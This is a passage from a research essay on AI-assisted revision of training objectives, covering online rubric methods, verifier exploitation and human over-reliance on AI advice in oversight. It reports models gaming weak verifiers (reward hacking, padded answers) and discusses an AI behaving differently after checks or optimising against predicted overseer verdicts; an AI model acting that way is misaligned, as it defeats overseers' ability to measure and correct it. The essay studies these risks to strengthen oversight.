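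OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally and adopted a clarification that models may write political content for a general audience. It refused to allow more political content tailored to individuals, despite substantial support from participants, because of the risk of large-scale targeting. It also postponed a change to allow erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI notes that participants judged each behavior in isolation and did not, for example, weigh erotica against children's safety or emotional reliance.

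The refusal on targeted politics is a good argument for human review. Someone who ranks four responses to one prompt has little reason to consider the harm of sending personalized propaganda to millions of people. A drafting system that maximized agreement with those rankings would have neglected that harm. But human review also lets a company overrule the public for its own reasons, and OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

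### What AI drafts leave out

Some proposals give AI a much larger role, in which people answer questions and a model writes the whole constitution. There is little direct evidence on what such a document would omit. The closest comes from an experiment, *Can AI agents make law?*, in which Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had models from six families draft constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents. In each of the 40 sessions, a single model played several characters, who debated and voted. The sessions produced 627 clauses in total.

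Only 13 of the 40 drafts included provisions about humans. Even in the 20 sessions where humans had access to the AI world, only nine drafts did. The instructions partly explain this, because they described humans as visitors and included no request for rules about them. A company requesting a rulebook for its chatbot would presumably mention the users, but it might not mention the people a user is writing about, or the neighbor downstairs from the coffee robot. Ricaud and Galushko conclude that a person has to write human accountability into the instructions.

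Different models also left out different things. Two of the six families wrote 27 of the 33 clauses that mentioned humans. Comparing drafts from several families is therefore an easy way to find some omissions, though not those that all the drafts share.

Other clauses sounded complete but lacked details they needed to work. Of the 86 clauses about shutting down an agent, only 18 specified who could do it. Clauses also commonly required due process without naming anyone to provide it. The second-opinion rule has the same weakness. It doesn't specify who decides whether a diagnosis is serious, so the model will fill that gap unless someone does so before training.

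## Letting AI add criteria while a model trains

When OpenAI or Cisco uses AI to draft a rule, a person still decides whether to adopt it. The fastest way to revise an objective omits that step. While one model trains, another reads its answers, writes new scoring criteria and applies them before the next training update. This can cut the revision delay from weeks to minutes, but a bad criterion takes effect just as quickly, before any overseer has read it.

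### How a rubric becomes a reward

Researchers have tried this mainly with rubrics, because it is easy to add a criterion to a list. Each prompt has its own rubric. A verifier, the model that checks answers against the rubric, gives a yes or no for each criterion, and a common formula turns the results into a reward:

R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ (positive wₖ)

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the verifier finds that the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. Criteria with negative weights describe things an answer should avoid.

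Suppose a user with a serious diagnosis asks a chatbot about surgery, and the chatbot writes two answers. Answer 1 is thorough but tells the user not to bother with a second opinion. Answer 2 leaves out the side effects but encourages a second opinion.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the main treatment options | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists the side effects of surgery | 3 | Yes | No |
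| Recommends discussing next steps with a doctor | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Invents a statistic | −4 | No | No |
| **Reward** | | **1.00** | **0.70** |
| Added: supports getting a second opinion | 5 | No | Yes |
| **New reward** | | **0.67** | **0.80** |

All the experiments below use a training algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. It would favor Answer 1 under the original rubric and Answer 2 once the new criterion is added. If every answer in the group gets the same mark on a criterion, that criterion doesn't change how the answers compare with the average, so the model learns nothing from it.

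### OnlineRubrics

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, describe a method, OnlineRubrics, that would have a chance of adding that fifth criterion. It starts from a rubric that people or a model wrote in advance, and repeats these steps throughout training:

1. The current model and a control model each answer the prompt eight times. The control is either the model as it was before training or the model from the previous step.
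2. An extractor, OpenAI's o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs. It looks for differences that the rubric misses, including signs of reward hacking, and turns them into weighted criteria.
3. The extractor merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. A verifier scores the answers against the old and new criteria together.
5. GRPO updates the model.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards any answer that mentions limewater turning milky. One answer adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while another adds an irrelevant fact about solubility. Both get full marks until the extractor compares them.

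Rezaei and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on 1,500 general prompts with human-written rubrics. They tested it on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares the trained model's answers with those of a reference model. A second version of the score corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Criteria used in training | Win rate (%) | Win rate corrected for length (%) |
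|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Human-written, fixed | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Same, plus criteria drawn from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 |
| Same, plus OnlineRubrics with the starting model as control | 54.0 | 31.5 |
| Same, plus OnlineRubrics with the previous step as control | 55.0 | 30.4 |

The second column of results, which accounts for length, deserves more attention than the first. There, the fixed rubrics produced no improvement, and the best OnlineRubrics variant beat them by 3.5 points instead of 8.6. The trained models also did slightly better on held-out prompts that used only human-written criteria (63.2 compared with 61.0), so they had not merely learned to satisfy the extractor. In a separate run on expert science prompts, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 36.2% to 38.1%.

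Comparing two answers also worked better than examining one. But the extractor's instructions allow it to draw criteria only from the two answers, not from its own knowledge. If all sixteen answers discourage a second opinion, no pair differs on that point, and the extractor is not supposed to raise it.

The procedure also does little to stop bad criteria. One of the paper's sample prompts is about making a hydrocarbon from the chemical glyoxal, yet several of the new criteria shown for it concern a protein that protects neurons. This may be only a mix-up in the figure, but nothing in the procedure would catch such a criterion, because the model is instructed to keep everything that is not redundant when it merges duplicates.

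### What Proposition 1 guarantees

Rezaei and colleagues support the method with a mathematical argument. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, and the rubric lists only some of them. Training on the rubric then moves the model's parameters in a somewhat wrong direction. If g_U is the average update under the true reward and g_R the average update under the rubric, Proposition 1 gives a limit on the error:

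‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ √(E‖∇ log π‖²) × total weight of the unlisted criteria

The square root measures how sensitive the model's answers are to small changes in its parameters. The rubric affects only the second factor, the total weight of the unlisted criteria. If two criteria are unlisted, with weights of 5 and 3, adding the one with weight 5 to the rubric lowers that total from 8 to 3 and reduces the limit on the error by more than 60%.

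The proposition assumes that every criterion in the rubric is true and has the right weight. An extractor can break this assumption. For example, if it adds a criterion of weight 4 that people do not care about, the same proof still works if that weight is included in the total, which rises from 8 to 12. Adding criteria therefore improves the guarantee only when the true criteria the extractor adds have more total weight than the false ones.

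Even with true criteria, the guarantee is only an upper limit on the error, and the actual error need not fall each time the limit does. The limit also cannot fall below the weight of the criteria the extractor never identifies. Like the assistant that could not detect well-being in the content feed, an extractor could keep improving the rubric while still missing the most important criterion. Rezaei and colleagues present their method as a way to reduce the unlisted weight, not to recover every true criterion.

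### DR Tulu's evolving rubrics

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, used a related method to train a research agent, a model that searches the web and writes reports with citations. Their method differs from OnlineRubrics in four ways:

- The starting rubric comes from a web search on the question, so it can include facts that the model writing it did not know. These criteria stay in use throughout training.
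- The rubric writer compares all the sampled answers with one another, along with the search results behind them. There is no control model.
- It writes negative criteria as well as positive ones. For example, it can penalize an agent that copies its sources word for word to make its citations look precise.
- After each step, the method deletes any added criterion on which all the answers got the same score. It keeps a limited number of the rest, starting with those that separate the answers most.

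Training improved the agent's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, but the evolving criteria account for only a small part of that gain. Without them, the average over three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, though the gap grew as training went on. Shao and colleagues found that a higher reward during training did not always mean better benchmark results.

The last of the four differences keeps the rubric short, but it is a problem for neglected attributes. Suppose the rubric writer adds a criterion that rewards supporting a second opinion, but none of the current answers does so. They all score zero, so the method deletes the criterion. This has no effect at that step, but if the model later happens to write an answer that supports a second opinion, that answer won't be rewarded for it unless the rubric writer has thought of the criterion again.

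A developer does not need a stronger model to write the criteria. When Shao and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, the model from which DR Tulu started, for both writing and judging, the agent still gained 4.4 points in the first 1,000 steps, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models. This makes the method cheap to run, but the model writing the criteria may have the same gaps as the model in training.

### When the verifier is wrong

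None of these results directly shows whether a model trained on an AI-written rubric gets worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. The closest test comes from Mahmoud and colleagues at the training-data company Scale AI, who trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts with machine-generated rubrics. They separated two reasons a score might mislead. The verifier may give an answer credit it hasn't earned, or the rubric may leave out something that matters.

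To study the verifier, they trained one version of the model with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger and more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but had no influence on training. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the model had just begun to get credit and calculated:

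exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

| Training verifier | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel judged that about two thirds of the model's apparent new gains were not real. This estimate is cautious, because a gain was left out of the count if even one panel model accepted it. Models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in false gains, so a larger model does not solve the problem. Scores on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, also confirmed the problem. With the weak verifier, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. With the strong verifier, it reached 0.316 by the end.

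The verifier made ordinary mistakes. In 36% of them, it gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, such as one of two required facts. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. The strong verifier made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a verifier that gave credit for a criterion the answer hadn't met. The criterion required the chatbot to ask where a patient lived, but the answer only noted that guidelines vary by region. In a larger test, Fan and Yoon took answers that had earned credit and deleted the content that had earned it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. Adding the right criterion during training may therefore change little. For example, a criterion about seeking a second opinion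 is almost worthless if the verifier accepts "some patients like to talk to other doctors" as support for one.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found an easy-to-compute warning sign. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrows while the model is absorbing what the rubric requires. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, although the training reward was still rising. A developer could use this to decide when to stop training. But the measure uses the rubric as the target, so it cannot show that the rubric is missing something.

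### When the rubric is incomplete

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the medical model trained with the strong verifier against the untrained model on 500 prompts. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without the rubrics.

| Quality (1–7) | Untrained | Trained |
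|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The content of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, while less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. It is much harder to list all the ways an answer could be wrong, bloated or misleading than to list what it should mention. So the model's answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the share of safety-disclaimer criteria they met rose from 26% to 60%. Longer answers also contained more false claims. Completeness played much the same role here as ad revenue did in the content feed example.

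Better verification roughly halved the fall in overall quality on medical prompts and reduced it from 1.65 to 0.31 points on science prompts. But the trained science model still won only 37.6% of the comparisons without rubrics.

The effect was much weaker on HealthBench's prompts, where overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. Doctors wrote the rubrics for these prompts, and 22.5% of the weight went to correctness and avoiding bad content. This is some evidence that a more balanced rubric gives a more accurate picture, although the model had trained on the machine-generated rubrics in both cases.

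The experiment is not a full test of AI-revised objectives. Machines wrote the rubrics, which then stayed fixed, so the results show the danger of leaving an AI-written objective unchanged, not of letting AI update it. Mahmoud and colleagues name online updating as a next step. They ran each setup only once and did not prove that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline.

The judges were also models. On a separate set of answers, they agreed with medical and science experts about as much as experts usually agree with one another, but they could still miss the same problems as the rubrics. The instructions for judges without rubrics named the first five qualities in the table and especially emphasized factual errors, so the experiment compares a long, specific list with a short, general one. If the trained model had become more likely to discourage second opinions, scoring with either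 list might not have revealed it.

Online revision might well have prevented some of this damage. An extractor that compares a 5,800-character answer with a 2,100-character one should easily detect the padding, and OnlineRubrics did produce criteria against excessive detail. False claims are harder to catch, because the extractor has to be able to identify them as false.

### Repairing, replacing and dropping criteria

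Three methods from 2026 are meant to make rubrics harder to exploit. They intervene at different times, and only two can add to the rubric.

RubricArmor looks for weaknesses in a rubric before training begins. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have one model attack the rubric by writing a bad answer that meets every criterion. In a simple example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only for "Paris", so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. A second model confirms that the flaw is real and serious. A third revises the rubric, and further checks ensure that the bad answer now loses marks and the other criteria are still in place. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

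Yang and colleagues tested whether rubrics gave the better of two answers a higher score. Rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt did so 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. When RubricArmor's attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing an actual bad answer, accuracy fell to 71.7%. The repaired rubrics were hardly any longer, so the gain came from better criteria. Models trained on them also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that corrected for length or style. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes by the model confirming the flaws can end up in the rubric.

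*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces criteria that have stopped being useful while a model trains. The model, a small one, learns to write video scripts and produces eight for each request. When all eight get full marks on a criterion, GPT-5.4 may replace it with one that addresses a remaining difference between the scripts. It can replace up to three criteria at a time. In one case, every script included the required elements of a ghost story, so GPT-5.4 replaced that criterion with one about whether the ending explained the ghost.

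Replacements that targeted flaws worked best, raising the average score from 72.0 with fixed rubrics to 75.8. Replacements that rewarded strengths reached 74.0. This fits the finding that rubrics contain too few penalties. GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and scored the final scripts, which could have inflated the gain, but people also favored RARE. In 60 blind comparisons, they preferred the RARE script 38 times and the fixed-rubric script 13 times. Adding criteria during training does not always help, since an adapted version of DR Tulu's method scored 70.4, slightly below fixed rubrics.

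RARE keeps a criterion that every answer fails, because it may be an unmet need. This is better for neglected attributes than DR Tulu's rule. RARE could also remove a criterion that every answer meets, which worries me less in fiction than it would in medicine. Once every answer recommends seeing a doctor, for example, RARE could drop the criterion for that advice, and the model could then stop giving it without losing reward. Tian and colleagues found that their scripts mostly kept meeting the old requirements, but a developer should still exempt safety criteria from replacement.

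The third method, Rubric Dropout, ignores a random 30% to 50% of the existing criteria at each training step, so the model cannot depend on any single one for reward. It adds no new criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and used a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to track their real progress on different prompts. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for an 8-billion-parameter model.

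| | Medical: best score | Medical: late average | Science: best score | Science: late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout clearly slows the decline late in training. However, a developer who used every criterion and stopped at the best point would have done better than one who used dropout and kept going. But it is hard to know when to stop. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much as the verifier, while dropout is free.

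Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria are nearly identical and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises this to 50%, and it gave better results at every model size. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separate the answers did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because the model was already exploiting those criteria. DR Tulu also favors criteria that separate answers, so its developers have reason to check for the same effect.

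| Method | When it acts | When it can add a neglected attribute |
|---|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics | During training | If answers differ on it and the extractor sees which is better |
| DR Tulu | During training | Same, but it deletes the criterion if all answers then score alike |
| RubricArmor | Before training | If the attacker thinks of it and another model agrees that it matters |
| RARE | During training | If answers differ on it and an existing criterion is free to replace |
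| Rubric Dropout | During training | Never |

### Faults the extractor does not recognize

Seeing real behavior helps a model find omissions. OnlineRubrics did better with two answers than with one, and RubricArmor did better with a written bad answer than with a description. In both cases, the model can recognize a fault once an example draws attention to it.

Online revision could be worse than a fixed rubric when the model does not recognize a fault as one. Suppose the extractor compares Answer 1, which dismisses a second opinion, with Answer 2, which encourages one. It detects the difference but rates Answer 1 as more decisive, so it adds the criterion "gives a clear recommendation without sending the user elsewhere". Under the original rubric, two answers that tied on everything else would have received the same reward whatever their advice on second opinions. Now the answer that discourages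 them receives a higher reward, so training makes the model's advice on second opinions worse.

The people who tried OpenAI's sycophantic update liked it, and a model trained on such preferences might well write criteria that reward flattery. An extractor from another company helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

Fan and Yoon identify a related danger, that the rubric may drift toward whatever the model in training already does if revisions come from that model's answers. Their method, MetaRubric, pauses at the end of each training stage and lets AI clarify the wording of a criterion, but not change what it requires. Each edit must also improve agreement with reference judgments on separate cases. These limits are a sensible protection against drift, but they also rule out adding an attribute that the first rubric missed. Developers therefore have to accept some risk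 of drift to get any protection against missing attributes, and vice versa.

Criteria written for faults that a model recognizes may also catch some that it doesn't, because the two often occur together. For example, an answer that talks someone out of a second opinion may also be overconfident, so a criterion against overconfidence would catch some of these cases. But none of these experiments tested this by hiding an attribute from the extractor, as the robotics researchers did with features, and checking whether its criteria protected that attribute anyway. Until someone runs that test, the benchmark gains are mainly evidence that online revision fixes faults that models can recognize.

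A program could also compare the trained model with the untrained one to measure how the answers have changed, without deciding whether each change is good. If the trained model discourages second opinions five times as often as it did before, a person would want to know, even if the extractor does not identify a problem. A simple word count exposed ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins in the same way. The methods above do not report such changes, because they either turn a difference into a criterion or discard it.

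### Where a person could step back in

If people had to approve every criterion, the process would lose most of its speed. With 1,500 prompts, about eight new criteria each and three passes through the data, OnlineRubrics would produce about 36,000 criteria. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take 300 hours, while one of Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs took about a day and a half.

Less thorough checks are much cheaper. The times per item below are guesses.

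| Check | Work | Staff hours | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every criterion | 36,000 criteria, 30 seconds each | 300 | Training waits at every step |
| Sample the new criteria after each pass | 3 × 400 criteria, 30 seconds each | 10 | Two pauses of about 3 hours |
| Review measured changes in behavior after each pass | 3 × 100 changes, 2 minutes each | 10 | None extra, if other staff do it during the same pauses |
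| Compare the trained and untrained models blind | 60 pairs, 3 people, 5 minutes each | 15 | Release waits about 5 hours |

If 1% of new criteria are bad, a random sample of 400 has a 98% chance of including at least one bad one. The sample would probably miss a single harmful criterion that affects one prompt, but the damage from that is small. It is good for finding mistakes the extractor makes repeatedly, which matter more because they affect many prompts.

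The reviews of changed behavior and the blind comparison can reveal an attribute that no criterion mentions, which reading the criteria cannot do. In the blind comparison, people should see the answers without the rubric or a list of qualities to rate. With RubricArmor, people can review the rubrics before training starts, so no expensive chips sit idle during the review.

The last three checks together would add about half a day to a run of a day and a half. I would accept that delay for any model that gives people medical advice. The pauses are much less useful if the developer cannot act on what reviewers find, so the developer should save a copy of the model before each pass. Removing a bad criterion then means repeating only one pass.

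## Keeping human judgement independent of the AI's advice

Human approval protects an objective only if overseers sometimes withhold it. Overseers who accept nearly everything an assistant drafts add to the revision delay and catch few mistakes. Researchers use the term over-reliance for accepting an assistant's advice even when it is wrong. How often this happens depends a good deal on what people see and when.

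### Critiques that help people find flaws

Early experiments mostly counted the flaws people found. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained a model to criticize summaries of stories and articles. People found about 50% more flaws in a summary when they could see up to eight of the model's critiques than when they worked alone. In summaries where the writer had deliberately planted a flaw, people found it 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without.

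People with help from the model also seem to have searched less for flaws themselves. For every 100 critiques that people wrote alone, people with help submitted about 150, of which roughly 100 came from the model and only about 50 were their own, although some of the model's critiques probably covered flaws they would have found anyway. They edited just 15.3% of the model's critiques that they adopted.

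Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to find bugs in code. Reviewers started from a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. Their reviews were more thorough than those of people working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. The reviewers often deleted comments but seldom added any, and they helped mainly by removing invented bugs and nitpicks.

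This is a problem for revising objectives because overseers who start from an assistant's list will probably delete some false flags but are less likely to add an attribute the list leaves out. Later researchers looked more closely at how people respond when the AI is wrong and whether a different display would help.

### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI fact-checker and tested it on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained people had rated each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict was the answer key.

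The fact-checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It made 50 attempts at each sentence, and a program discarded the badly formatted ones. The most common verdict became the final one, with:

confidence = attempts that gave the final verdict / all attempts kept

When confidence was 0.62 or lower, people decided instead of the AI. On these 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of ordinary raters was right 71.3% of the time.

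| Who decided | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Individual raters | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of raters | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with raters deciding low-confidence cases | 89.3% |
| Same, with the AI's evidence shown to raters | 91.3% |

People improved the result even though they were less accurate than the AI overall, because they did better on the sentences that were hard for the AI. Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 cutoff using the same sentences they measured the gain on, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

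For the low-confidence sentences, nine groups of raters then saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, and a tenth saw none of it. The table compares three of the groups. The 45% figure is an estimate based on the other numbers.

| What individual raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
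| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped raters most when the AI was right, but made them do much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Evidence alone was the only display that helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. If these rates held elsewhere, adding the reasoning and verdicts would help overall only where the AI was right at least 74% of the time, and overseers reviewing a drafted amendment rarely know how often the AI is right.

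A likely explanation is that a verdict with reasons gives the rater a finished argument to agree with, and on hard cases a wrong argument can be as convincing as a right one. A confidence score gives the rater another reason to stop checking. Quotations leave the rater to draw the conclusion, and they can be sound even if the AI misread them. A verdict alone did not cause a statistically significant drop when the AI was wrong, but a verdict with a confidence score did. The two results were close, so this is weak evidence that a verdict alone is safe.

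Raters relied too much on the AI's output despite several warnings that it could be misleading. A bonus that doubled their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy did not reduce over-reliance either. Showing raters two opposing arguments prevented over-reliance, but they did no better than unaided raters, perhaps because they ignored the extra text. Every form of help also made raters slower.

In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided individual accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%, and evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing raters the full output with a confidence score lowered accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. With practice, the raters had probably learned to find good evidence themselves, but a wrong verdict could still mislead them.

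Practice may also explain part of the 91.3%, because that group included people from earlier rounds, while the 89.3% came from the first round. In the later round, the combined accuracy was 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% without. The main reason to show evidence without verdicts is therefore that it does less harm.

### Labeling without an answer key

Many decisions about an objective have several defensible answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) studied one such task in a preregistered experiment with 410 people. Most of them labeled quotations from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 vaccines, using 20 labels such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labeled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups also saw GPT-4's suggestions.

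| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per quotation | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels that at least three people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |

People with suggestions were no faster, although they spent some of their extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. They felt more confident and said they understood the task better, but did no better on questions that tested their understanding. They adopted most of the suggestions even when they were told that the suggestions came from an AI.

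The suggestions also changed what someone would conclude from the data. Without them, only 4 quotations received the label for basing vaccine decisions on data, compared with 19 when the suggestions were used.

GPT-4 scored 0.47 out of 1 when Schroeder and colleagues compared its labels with those of unaided people, and 0.79 when they compared them with labels from people who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4 may have persuaded people because its labels were good, and the experiment can't rule this out because it had no answer key. But once people have seen the suggestions, their agreement is no longer independent evidence that the suggestions are right.

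A company that judges its drafting assistant by how many amendments the overseers approve could make the same mistake. In a workflow like Cisco's, a high acceptance rate for AI-written patches partly reflects how seeing the patch influences people's judgement. A unanimous vote is less reassuring if everyone read the same draft first. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gives a very small example. Four people who worked from the same AI critique of a research paper rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. An editor who saw only the ratings based on the AI critique would not know that one of the original reviewers had serious doubts.

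### Reading the cases before the summary

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, had 278 people judge products from customer reviews and an AI summary, which sometimes contradicted the reviews. The summary moved people's attitudes by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when they read it first, but by only 0.4 when they read the reviews first. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. People also tended to underestimate how much the summary had influenced them, so asking overseers whether they feel influenced is a weak safeguard.

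Overseers should read some of the original conversations before reading a summary of them. Anthropic's monitoring of computer use starts with summaries and then moves to the conversations, which makes sense for finding a few suspicious accounts among many. But overseers who are deciding whether to change a rule can start with ten conversations, which take little time to read.

Advice can still sway people who have formed their own opinion first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates, then gave final estimates after seeing an AI's. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. The advice pulled experts toward the AI's estimate whether or not that improved their answer, and the pull was apparently stronger under time pressure. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*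 (2026), a study of 27 people, participants who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's. Confidence can lead people to keep a wrong answer as well as a right one, but an overseer who has already thought about a case is at least less likely to accept the AI's answer by default.

### How far these results apply to values

The Google DeepMind team chose fact-checking partly because it has clearer right answers. In a 2024 talk, *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers said fact-checking has an arguably more objective ground truth than judgments about preference or quality. Clearer answers let researchers measure over-reliance on the AI directly, but they also make fact-checking a limited model of decisions about values.

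The decision about the second-opinion rule is partly factual. Overseers need to know how often the chatbot discourages second opinions, whether users were harmed, and whether the new rule conflicts with an old one. The fact-checking results apply fairly well to these questions, and a sensible default is for the advising AI to give overseers evidence without a verdict.

Other parts depend on values, such as how much unrequested advice is acceptable if it prevents a few wrong treatments. For these, the labeling experiment is a closer comparison, because reasonable people can disagree and nobody can look up the answer. But its participants were applying someone else's categories, with little at stake. Overseers can take longer, consult doctors and argue with one another, which may reduce over-reliance. The pathology results are a reason not to assume that expertise is enough to prevent it.

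Over-reliance is also harder to recognize in decisions about values. If an overseer reads an AI's argument for patients' autonomy and changes their mind, the AI may have misled them or helped them understand their own values better. Without a record of what the overseer thought beforehand, nobody would know that their view had changed, though the record cannot show which of these happened.

### Could an AI predict the overseers' verdict?

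Bridgers discussed a more ambitious use of AI help in the comments on an Alignment Forum post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues. Carefully chosen people would discuss a series of questions. An AI would turn their answers into a draft constitution and show how it would apply in different scenarios. The people would criticize the draft, and the AI would revise it or object if the criticisms contradicted one another. Bridgers argued that people must stay involved because a value is a human value only if people hold it.

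A commenter agreed that information about human values has to come from people, but doubted that more careful deliberation would make people consistent. People's conclusions can depend on what they happened to read or how someone framed an argument, and their snap judgments may be part of what matters to them. The commenter wanted AI to learn an account of human values that is robust to such inconsistency. A committee is a physical system, so a good enough AI could predict its verdict on a draft and use the prediction as feedback. The committee would not need to meet, and people would have less opportunity to manipulate the process.

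Bridgers replied that people would have to check whether the predictions were accurate. If they were, people could do less, but values change, and a capable AI might behave differently after the checks.

The commenter's argument assumes that the AI's predictions are accurate, which is hard to establish where accuracy matters most. If an AI matched 300 randomly chosen verdicts without a mistake, its error rate would probably be below 1% on similar decisions. But many important revisions concern harms that nobody has considered before, so there are no similar verdicts to compare with its predictions. Current models were also poor at predicting experts' preferences in the TASTE experiment.

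Even a low error rate could be a problem if the AI uses its predictions of human verdicts to choose among its own drafts. Suppose it wrongly predicts approval for 2% of bad drafts. If it writes 100 bad drafts and the errors are independent, there is an 87% chance that it wrongly predicts approval for at least one. The predicted verdict then becomes another proxy, and searching for drafts that score well on it tends to find bad drafts that it wrongly scores as good.

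The prediction also has to specify what the committee reads, and in what order. If members would approve a draft after reading the AI's argument but reject it after reading the original cases, the AI could accurately predict either verdict. If the committee relies too much on the AI, even a perfect prediction of its verdict would reflect that over-reliance.

This instability is also a problem for Bridgers's proposal, because having an AI present a finished draft and argue with its critics is similar to showing fact-checkers the displays that misled them. The proposal's best feature is that people answer the questions before the AI drafts anything. Human values come from people, but that leaves open which people should decide and how often a developer should ask them.

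Predictions could still help decide where people spend their time. The AI could predict people's verdicts, and people could decide the cases where it is uncertain, plus a random sample of the rest, before seeing its predictions. The random sample is needed because an AI can be confident about a harm it does not understand. For major changes, people should vote even if the result is predictable, because predicting their votes does not amount to getting their consent.

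### Breaking a large decision into small ones

Writing detailed rules from scratch is hard, and approving a long draft invites over-reliance. Answering small questions may be a good compromise. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, tested this on plans for websites:

1. The user makes a short request, such as a site for sharing recipes.
2. An AI divides the plan into a tree of topics.
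3. For each topic, it asks the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know".
4. It summarizes the answers and uses them to adjust the remaining topics.
5. It writes the full plan.

Zhou and colleagues started from detailed plans based on 37 real websites and measured what share of the requirements the AI recovered.

| Model writing the plan | Ordinary conversation | Small decisions |
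|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.9% | 55.4% |

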